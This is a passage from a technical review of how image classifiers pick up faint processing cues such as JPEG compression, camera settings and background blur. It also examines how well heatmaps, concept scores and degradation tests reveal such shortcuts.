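| Dogs | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If quality had nothing to do with the animal, each cell would be expected to contain 50 pictures. For each cell, square the difference between the actual and the expected number and divide by the expected number. Here that is 10²/50 = 2, and the four cells add up to χ² = 8. Cramér's V is

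V = √(χ² / (n(m − 1))),

where n is the number of pictures and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. This gives √(8/200) = 0.2. Someone who looked only at the quality setting and called every quality-75 picture a cat would be right 60% of the time.

Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 in the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000. In a table of cats and dogs like the one above, a V of 0.047 would let someone guess the animal correctly only about 52% of the time.

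However, V can be low even when a few classes are strongly correlated with JPEG settings. Suppose there were 22 equally common settings. V would be 0.047 if every class had an extra 5% or so of its pictures in one setting. It would also be 0.047 if about two classes in 1,000 had all their pictures in one setting and the pictures in every other class were spread evenly across the settings. A network could learn a useful shortcut for those two classes, even though V for the whole dataset looks negligible.

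Some of the measured association may also be due to chance. In a finite collection, the share of each setting varies somewhat between classes even if settings and classes are unrelated, and the uncorrected formula counts this variation as association. With 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, unrelated settings would give a V of about √(999/1,280,000) = 0.028. For the larger ImageNet, with about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 classes, V would be about 0.039. If Stojnić and colleagues used the uncorrected formula, removing the part expected by chance leaves roughly 0.038 and 0.054. The larger dataset would still have the stronger correlation, but both correlations would be even weaker than reported.

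### Planting a JPEG cue in ImageNet

Stojnić and colleagues tested how such correlations affect a network by introducing stronger ones into the training pictures. They combined 11 quality levels from 75 to 95 with two colour resolutions to get 22 JPEG settings, and assigned one setting at random to each of the 1,000 classes. Each training picture received its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. At p = 0, the setting carries no information about the class, and at p = 1, all the pictures in a class share one setting. V is roughly equal to p in this design.

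They trained a new ResNet-50 on each of seven versions of the dataset and tested it in several ways. As p rose:

- a linear classifier could read the JPEG setting from the embedding more accurately, starting from close to chance at p = 0
- accuracy on the original test pictures stayed about the same for weak correlations and then fell increasingly
- accuracy rose on test pictures that the researchers had recompressed to carry the same cue as the training set
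- the gap between the helpful and harmful nearest-neighbour arrangements widened.

The difference in results between the two test sets is the most convincing evidence. Both sets contain the same photographs with different compression, so the networks trained with a strong cue must have used the compression to choose labels.

The networks can't have used the JPEG setting alone. Each setting belonged to about 45 classes, so even at p = 1 a network using only the setting would be right only about 2% of the time. The setting helps by ruling out other classes. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, but only about five would share any one setting, so a network that recognises a dog and the JPEG setting has only those few breeds to tell apart. It can therefore do well in training while learning fewer of the finer differences between breeds. This probably explains part of the drop in accuracy on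 ordinary pictures, where the setting no longer narrows the choice.

Planting a JPEG cue also made embeddings more informative about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture (the size of the lens opening), none of which were part of the cue. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network becomes sensitive to faint traces in general. This seems right, since compression, resizing and camera processing all alter fine detail, and a feature that responds to one will often respond to the others. The team found the same trends in two vision transformers, and also when they replaced the JPEG cue with a resizing cue that used 13 sizes.

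Networks pick up these traces easily. In all the ResNet-50s that the researchers examined layer by layer, a linear classifier could predict processing and camera settings well from the output of the second of five blocks, and better from the third. In deeper blocks, the traces faded in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept getting clearer in the one trained with a strong JPEG cue. So a network trained on ordinary ImageNet seems to discard much of this information before predicting a label, while one trained with the planted cue keeps it because it helps predict the label.

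In a variation, only some of the classes had a fixed setting, and pictures in the other classes got random ones. The researchers report that fixing the setting for a given share of classes had a stronger effect than fixing it for the same share of pictures in every class. Much of this difference may be due to the first method producing a stronger correlation. Fixing the setting for 20% of the classes gives a V of about √0.2 = 0.45, whereas fixing it for 20% of the pictures in every class gives a V of 0.2.

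### Camera settings in captioned pictures

The encoders most sensitive to traces were trained on captions instead of class labels, so Stojnić and colleagues looked for similar correlations in Re-LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 40 million of its pictures still have Exif data. They grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that many topics had typical camera settings. For example, photographers used longer lenses for football than for plots of land, and exposure times for birds differed from those for kitchens.

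They selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures and trained an encoder from scratch on each with CLIP's method. A random selection had a V of 0.255 between topics and combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. To strengthen the correlation, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination, which raised V to 0.396. To weaken it, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. (These values aren't directly comparable with those for ImageNet, since they involve different and probably far more numerous categories.)

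Stronger correlation consistently made traces interfere more with finding the right class, and weaker correlation tended to make them interfere less. The encoder trained on the weakest correlation also recognised classes best, and the one trained on the strongest did worst. How accurately a classifier could read the settings from the embeddings followed no clear pattern. The researchers reasonably regard interference as the more important measure, but if encoders became more dependent on traces, one would expect the traces to also become easier to read.

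Choosing pictures by topic also changes the encoder's training data. In the strong-correlation set, each combination of settings covers only 40 topics, so the encoder trains on less varied pictures for each combination. The overall shares of the topics stayed broadly similar across the three sets, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Whether natural correlations explain released models

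The planted-cue experiments show that a strong correlation is enough to make a network rely on JPEG settings, but not that the weak correlation in ImageNet explains why released models are sensitive to them. A V of 0.047 corresponds to a p of about 0.05, and weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy in the planted-cue experiment.

Stojnić and colleagues also compared released models of four architectures, each trained on the smaller or the larger ImageNet. Those trained on the larger one, where V is higher, carried stronger traces and suffered more interference from them. But the larger ImageNet also has about 20 times as many classes and 11 times as many pictures, and the training recipes differed slightly. Having to separate 21,000 classes might push a network towards finer detail even if JPEG settings were perfectly balanced.

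The other evidence is that the network trained at p = 0 carried weaker JPEG traces than the network trained on the original files. The researchers take this as confirmation that ImageNet's natural correlation has an effect. Another plausible explanation is that training on every class at all 22 settings made the network less sensitive to compression, just as training on blurred pictures makes networks less sensitive to blur. The original files have less deliberate variety in compression. A fairer control would balance the settings by selecting pictures, without recompressing any.

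One of their controls is evidence against correlation as the whole explanation. They trained networks on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated for the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The networks' sensitivity was close to that of a ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet pictures, even though no camera took the generated pictures and their compression did not vary.

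| Training pictures | JPEG setting read correctly | Resizing read correctly | JPEG interference | Resizing interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Generated, same JPEG setting | 29.9% | 61.6% | 2.0 points | 6.1 points |

Interference here means the gap in accuracy between the helpful and harmful arrangements. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to imitate the traces in its training photographs, including their correlation with content. That is possible, but they did not measure such a correlation in the generated pictures. A simpler explanation is that networks need fine detail to recognise fur, feathers and edges, and that compression and resizing disturb the features they use for this. Any network that uses fine detail would then be sensitive to compression and resizing, and a correlation between this processing and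 the class would add to that sensitivity.

Released caption-trained encoders are even harder to explain, because CLIP's training images are private and outsiders can't calculate their V. The Re-LAION experiment is probably the best evidence that natural correlations matter for these encoders, because it weakened a real correlation by selecting images, without altering their pixels. It supports correlation as one cause of CLIP's sensitivity, but doesn't show how much comes from correlation and how much from the way CLIP was trained.

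### Blur, colour changes and removal after training

The strength of these traces depends heavily on how a model is trained. Self-supervised models usually learn from pictures that software has randomly blurred, recoloured or turned grey. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was why they carried weaker traces, so they trained CLIP-style encoders on about 15 million captioned pictures with and without such changes. The changes greatly reduced the JPEG, sharpening and resizing traces and their influence on class predictions. Camera traces weakened less, and less consistently. But heavy alteration can't be the only protection, because SigLIP, another family trained on captions, doesn't use it and still has weaker JPEG traces than CLIP.

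Stojnić and colleagues tried the same remedy on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Adding Gaussian blur alone noticeably reduced sensitivity to JPEG and resizing and slightly lowered accuracy, but it had little effect on sensitivity to the camera used. This fits Jang and Tong's earlier finding that training on blur shifts a network towards coarser patterns. A network often trained on blurred pictures can't rely on faint compression traces in their finest detail. Cameras also differ in colour and contrast, which blur preserves. Adding random colour changes and greyscale to the blur reduced both kinds of sensitivity by a large factor.

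For encoders that already exist, the researchers developed a method that adds one linear layer after the encoder and leaves the encoder itself unchanged. Training alternates between two steps:

1. A linear classifier learns to name the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
2. The layer changes so that the classifier's answers become as close as possible to an even guess. It also moves pictures with the same setting apart, while keeping each embedding close to the original.

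The researchers repeated the pair of steps ten times. The next table shows how each remedy affected the ResNet-50. The camera column lists the difference between the two conditions of the two-camera test.

| Remedy | JPEG setting read correctly | JPEG interference | Resizing interference | Camera interference | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
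| Blur, colour changes and greyscale in training | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Linear layer afterwards | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Each remedy lowered accuracy by about one point, and the two together lowered it by 1.7, but JPEG interference almost disappeared. Although the layer was trained only on JPEG settings, it also reduced interference from resizing and cameras, which is further evidence that an encoder represents these traces in overlapping ways. The layer maintained or slightly raised accuracy on the released encoders the researchers tried, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2.

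None of the remedies erased the traces. With both in place, a linear classifier still identified the JPEG setting 24.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A linear layer can hide information from a later linear classifier only by removing some directions of the embedding or shrinking them almost to zero, which also removes or weakens any class information in those directions. This may have caused the one-point drop in accuracy.

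Weaker sensitivity to JPEG settings might also help when pictures look different from those in training. Training with blur, colour changes and greyscale raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches of the ImageNet classes, from 34.5% to 37.7% on drawings, cartoons and other renditions, and from 44.2% to 45.0% on the degraded photographs of ImageNet-C. These gains are only weak evidence that reduced JPEG sensitivity helps, because training on grey and blurred pictures should directly improve accuracy on sketches and blurred photographs. The linear layer is a better test, since its training involved only JPEG settings. It improved results in many cases, most of all for the encoders that had been most sensitive, but it sometimes worsened them for less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2.

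### Why the same sensitivity helps detect generated images

A simple classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings can detect generated images surprisingly well, including those from generators it wasn't trained on. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this ability has the same cause as the sensitivity to JPEG and cameras. Generators leave faint patterns in fine detail, and a detector can use these patterns if the encoder preserves that detail.

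Stojnić and colleagues tested this with the ResNet-50s from their planted-cue experiment. They labelled each picture real or generated by its nearest neighbour in a reference set. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% over 19 sets of generated pictures, where guessing gives 50%. The networks trained at p = 0.5 and p = 1 did noticeably better, although their training had included no generated images. The stronger planted cue had evidently made their embeddings more useful for detecting a different kind of trace.

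The result would be more convincing if the real and generated pictures had the same compression history. On a benchmark with GenImage's compression bias, an encoder that is more sensitive to JPEG compression will score higher even if it is no better at recognising generators. The same sensitivity can also mislead a detector. Ricker and colleagues built their deliberately biased detectors on CLIP features, which evidently contained enough information about compression for the detectors to learn opposite rules about it.

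Other research suggests that faint traces are only part of the explanation. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* cites a finding that CLIP features are largely independent of the low-level traces that forensic detectors use, and complement them. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) proposes that CLIP places real photographs in a compact cluster and most generated images outside it. Its evidence is a plot of CLIP embeddings for GenImage, but the real and generated images in that dataset also differ in compression and size, which could separate the two groups too.

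*Déjà VAE* (2026) describes work that poses a more direct challenge. Linear classifiers on the final embeddings of recent encoders, including DINOv3, matched specialised detectors on standard benchmarks. But they were "essentially blind" to real photographs that had only been through a diffusion model's autoencoder, which leaves the decoder's traces and changes little else. If the classifiers had relied mainly on those traces, they should have flagged these photographs as fake. DINOv3 also belongs to the self-supervised DINO family, which is among the least sensitive to JPEG and camera settings, so good detection can't require strong sensitivity to them.

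The two lines of evidence may be compatible, because they concern different encoders and different depths. In the ordinary ResNet-50, traces were easiest to read in the middle blocks and faded towards the end. The detector in *Déjà VAE* uses features from the intermediate layers of a frozen model and trains on photographs rebuilt by an autoencoder. Like the other detectors, it needed extra real photographs, blurred to match the rebuilt copies. Without them, it raised false alarms on 13% to 40% of degraded photographs.

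## Background blur as a hidden clue that heatmaps miss

Researchers can also use planted cues, like the JPEG settings that Stojnić and colleagues added to ImageNet, to test explanation methods. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The heatmaps usually highlighted a text tag but mostly missed a blurred background, even though a simple test on edited pictures had already shown that the networks relied on both.

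### Planting the cues

The networks had three tasks: estimating a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The planted cues were a pair of vertical stripes, a Gaussian blur of the background, and the letters "MGH", like a tag a hospital might print on its X-rays. Each cue appeared in only one class. In one training set, for example, every pre-puberty hand had the tag and no other hand did.

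To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers took test pictures that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue and counted how many switched to that class. They call the result the spurious score:

score = P(answer with the cue is class j, given that the answer without it is not j).

Suppose a network labels 160 hands as something other than pre-puberty. If 144 of them switch to pre-puberty when the tag is added, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

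This is a cue-editing test, and the normal networks serve as its control. Background blur moved more than 85% of a blur-reliant network's answers to one class but less than 10% of a normal network's, so general damage to the pictures can't explain the shift. These thresholds also made the test of the heatmaps relatively easy, because a network that relied on blur for only some of its answers would probably be harder to diagnose.

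### Heatmaps for the tag and the blur

The researchers tested four heatmap methods. The gradient method measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these measurements over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds them up as the picture brightens from black to normal. Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the network, keeping only positive signals.

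They compared each heatmap with a "correct" map that highlighted only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They call scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods.

| Pictures | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 |
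| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 |

The results for the stripes resembled those for the tag. The blur figures come from an appendix, where another table conflicts with them. That table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, without defining its measure. The lower figures fit the paper's text, which describes all four methods as performing poorly on blur.

The high scores for the tag are weaker evidence than they seem, because heatmaps also highlight the tag for normal networks, which ignore it. On tagged pictures, the similarity between these networks' heatmaps and the tag-only map was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. With the gradient method on dogs, the normal networks scored higher than the reliant ones, 0.76 against 0.71. A practitioner could easily conclude from such a heatmap that a sound network relied on the tag.

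The gap between the two columns probably exaggerates how much better the methods are at finding tags than blur. The correct map for a small tag is almost empty, so the measure rates any heatmap with large empty areas as similar to it. The correct map for blur covers the whole background, which a sparse heatmap can't match.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They applied the same measure to artificial heatmaps of a striped picture, and a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 while random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random images score close to 0, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how the heatmaps are prepared.

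### Why blur barely shows on a heatmap

Background blur is an absence of detail over a wide area. A small calculation shows why a gradient can miss it. Suppose a network recognises blur by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels along each row, and gives the blurred class the score

S = c − Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)²,

where c is a constant. More detail means a lower score. The gradient for pixel i is

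−2(2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁).

If three neighbouring pixels in a sharp picture have brightness 100, 120 and 100, the gradient for the middle one is −80. If blur has made all three equal, the gradient is 0. The heatmap is therefore blank over the smooth background, even though that smoothness is the reason for the high score. It highlights the sharp edges of the hand because the gradient method discards the minus sign. Someone looking at this heatmap would think the network relied on the hand.

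The other methods don't necessarily help. In this example, integrated gradients also gives 0 over the smooth area, because a darker version of a smooth area is still smooth. The noise that SmoothGrad adds cancels out in the average. Real networks are more complicated and their heatmaps are rarely completely blank, but the same problem can arise whenever a network responds to missing detail.

Even a perfect heatmap would simply highlight the whole background, and most people would conclude that the network recognised the scenery.

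*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to make heatmaps show features whose absence counts towards a class. The method computes the heatmap for that class on pictures from other classes, where the missing feature is present and counts against the class. In the example above, a heatmap for the blurred class, computed on a sharp picture, would show the background texture, with its gradient of −80, and the edges of the hand as evidence against that class.

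They tested the idea on skin photographs in which every benign mole had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant one did. A standard correction is to penalise the network during training when its heatmaps for benign moles highlight the patch. A network trained this way was 77% accurate on pictures without patches, but only 41% accurate when the patches were next to the malignant moles instead. It had apparently learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When the researchers also penalised the patch's effect on the "malignant" score, these figures rose to 81% and 59%. However, a patch is a distinct object, and they did not test a cue like blur.

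*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) draws separate heatmaps for coarse and fine detail using wavelets, which describe a picture as a sum of small patterns at different scales and places. This should help distinguish texture from scenery. But the fine patterns are almost absent from a blurred background, so a gradient can be close to zero there for the same reason as before. Applying the wavelet method to sharp pictures from other classes, as Hesse and colleagues do with ordinary heatmaps, might solve both problems.

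### Subtle cues in bird photographs

Adebayo and colleagues' "correct" maps are based on the assumption that a network that relies on the cue uses nothing else. But a network with a high spurious score may follow the tag when it is present and still use the bones. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by making the original content useless.

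They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels by blurring everything outside a central circle, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe or adding a watermark. The species no longer revealed the label, so a network had to use the alteration to do much better than guessing. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate.

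For these 70, nearly all of a heatmap's importance should fall within the area that the alteration could affect. SHAP, the best of the five methods, placed an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. SHAP's performance depended strongly on the type of alteration, and no method was consistently close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength of each alteration, with blurs from σ = 2 to σ = 10 pixels. The methods did not consistently assign more importance to stronger alterations, except when SHAP explained watermarks, so a heatmap can miss even a conspicuous blur. The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, which fits the calculation above.

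The failure may lie partly in how people read heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues used simple drawings of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole picture.

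Heatmaps can therefore contain evidence of a cue that has no particular location. But the classifier had learned from other networks with the same planted cue, so it does not solve how to find an unknown cue.

### Concept scores and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by supplying example pictures. A linear classifier finds the direction in the network's features that separates these examples from other pictures. The TCAV score measures how moving in that direction affects the network's output for the class.

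The scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but they did not reveal blur even when the researchers tested for it specifically. This is somewhat surprising, since the linear classifiers in the previous section could detect much fainter compression traces in the embeddings. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between reliant and normal networks for any of the cues.

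A variant called ACE finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into regions and grouping similar ones. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

The other explanation method ranks training pictures by how much they influence the network's answer to a test picture. When the test picture had the cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures also had it if the network relied on that cue. This worked for all three cues, including blur, but to find a reliance on blur, the user has to choose a test picture with a blurred background and notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common.

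A common quality check for such rankings can also be misleading. It measures the share of top pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture, and a higher share is supposed to be better. The share went up in the networks that relied on the cue, because pictures with the same cue were also in the same class, so these faulty networks looked more trustworthy.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

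In the user study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Reliant, not warned | Normal, warned | Reliant, warned |
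|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who received no warning did not conclusively reject the reliant classifiers with any of the methods. The explanations had some effect, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw training examples gave the normal classifiers the same rating.

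Only warned participants with TCAV scores rejected the reliant classifiers, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage here, because a cue appears among the scores only if somebody has already chosen it as a concept. The one-point differences also need some caution, because warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the reliant classifiers to the normal ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. The medians aren't separated by cue, so they don't show whether people found blur harder to detect than the tag.

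### Newer methods

Some recent methods look for patterns across many explanations, which could reveal cues that are hard to see in a single heatmap. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, brightened some of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart and trained networks on them. Like background blur, brightness has no single location. They could easily detect the cue by grouping similar heatmaps, but couldn't see it clearly in a map of the network's internal features.

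This is encouraging for cues like blur, and it supports Cardozo and colleagues' view that heatmaps contain more than people see in them. But a person still has to work out what the pictures in each group share, and Pahde and colleagues already knew which cue they had planted. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the same grouping method works poorly when features are complex or when very few training pictures break the link between cue and class.

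*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses a statistical test to compare three models' rankings over a whole dataset. This is more rigorous than inspecting heatmaps one by one, but it still only identifies locations, so it could show that a network used the background but not that it used the background's blur.

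Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the cue-editing test in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their system uses a language model to guess which cue a classifier relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and revises it if the classifier's scores don't fit. They tested it on 130 models built to depend on cues such as an object's colour or material, its surroundings, or the age or gender of a person in the picture. It outperformed similar systems that didn't check their conclusions. It also found that CLIP relies on traditional laboratory settings to recognise scientists.

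None of the categories Li and colleagues describe involves blur, compression or noise. The system also makes many of its test pictures with an image generator, which would add its own traces and complicate a test for faint ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's priors limit which tests it proposes. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so a current model would probably suggest a wider range of cues.

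### Testing for blur without suspecting it

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful mainly when somebody already knows which cue to look for. Their spurious score has the same limitation. They could calculate it for background blur because they had planted the blur themselves, but a hospital that received one of these networks would have had no reason to test for blur.

However, it could run the same set of degradations on every model, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. The hand X-ray dataset has 200 test pictures. Testing twenty altered versions of each, with several strengths of blur, JPEG compression, shrinking, noise, brightness and greyscale, would take only 4,000 predictions and no retraining, and nobody would have to interpret thousands of heatmaps.

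If blur changed 60 predictions and 55 of them became "pre-puberty", that would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the network had learned a shortcut. Networks sometimes favour one class on any unfamiliar picture, as ResNet-152 favoured "bottle" under strong noise. A sensible next step would be to check whether the "pre-puberty" training pictures are blurrier than the others.

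Such a set can miss cues that its operations don't test. Blurring the whole X-ray might not expose a network that had learned to recognise a sharp hand against a soft background, because the hand would become soft too. Zhou and colleagues' blur outside a central circle would be a useful addition, since it needs no outline of the hand. Blurring and compression would not add the letters "MGH" to a picture, so the set could easily miss that tag. Heatmaps are more useful for such cues because they can highlight a small object that nobody thought to test.

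Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a heatmap method before relying on it, by training a network that is certain to use a known cue and checking whether the method finds it. Developers could test a set of degradations in the same way, by planting several cues and seeing which ones the degradations fail to reveal.
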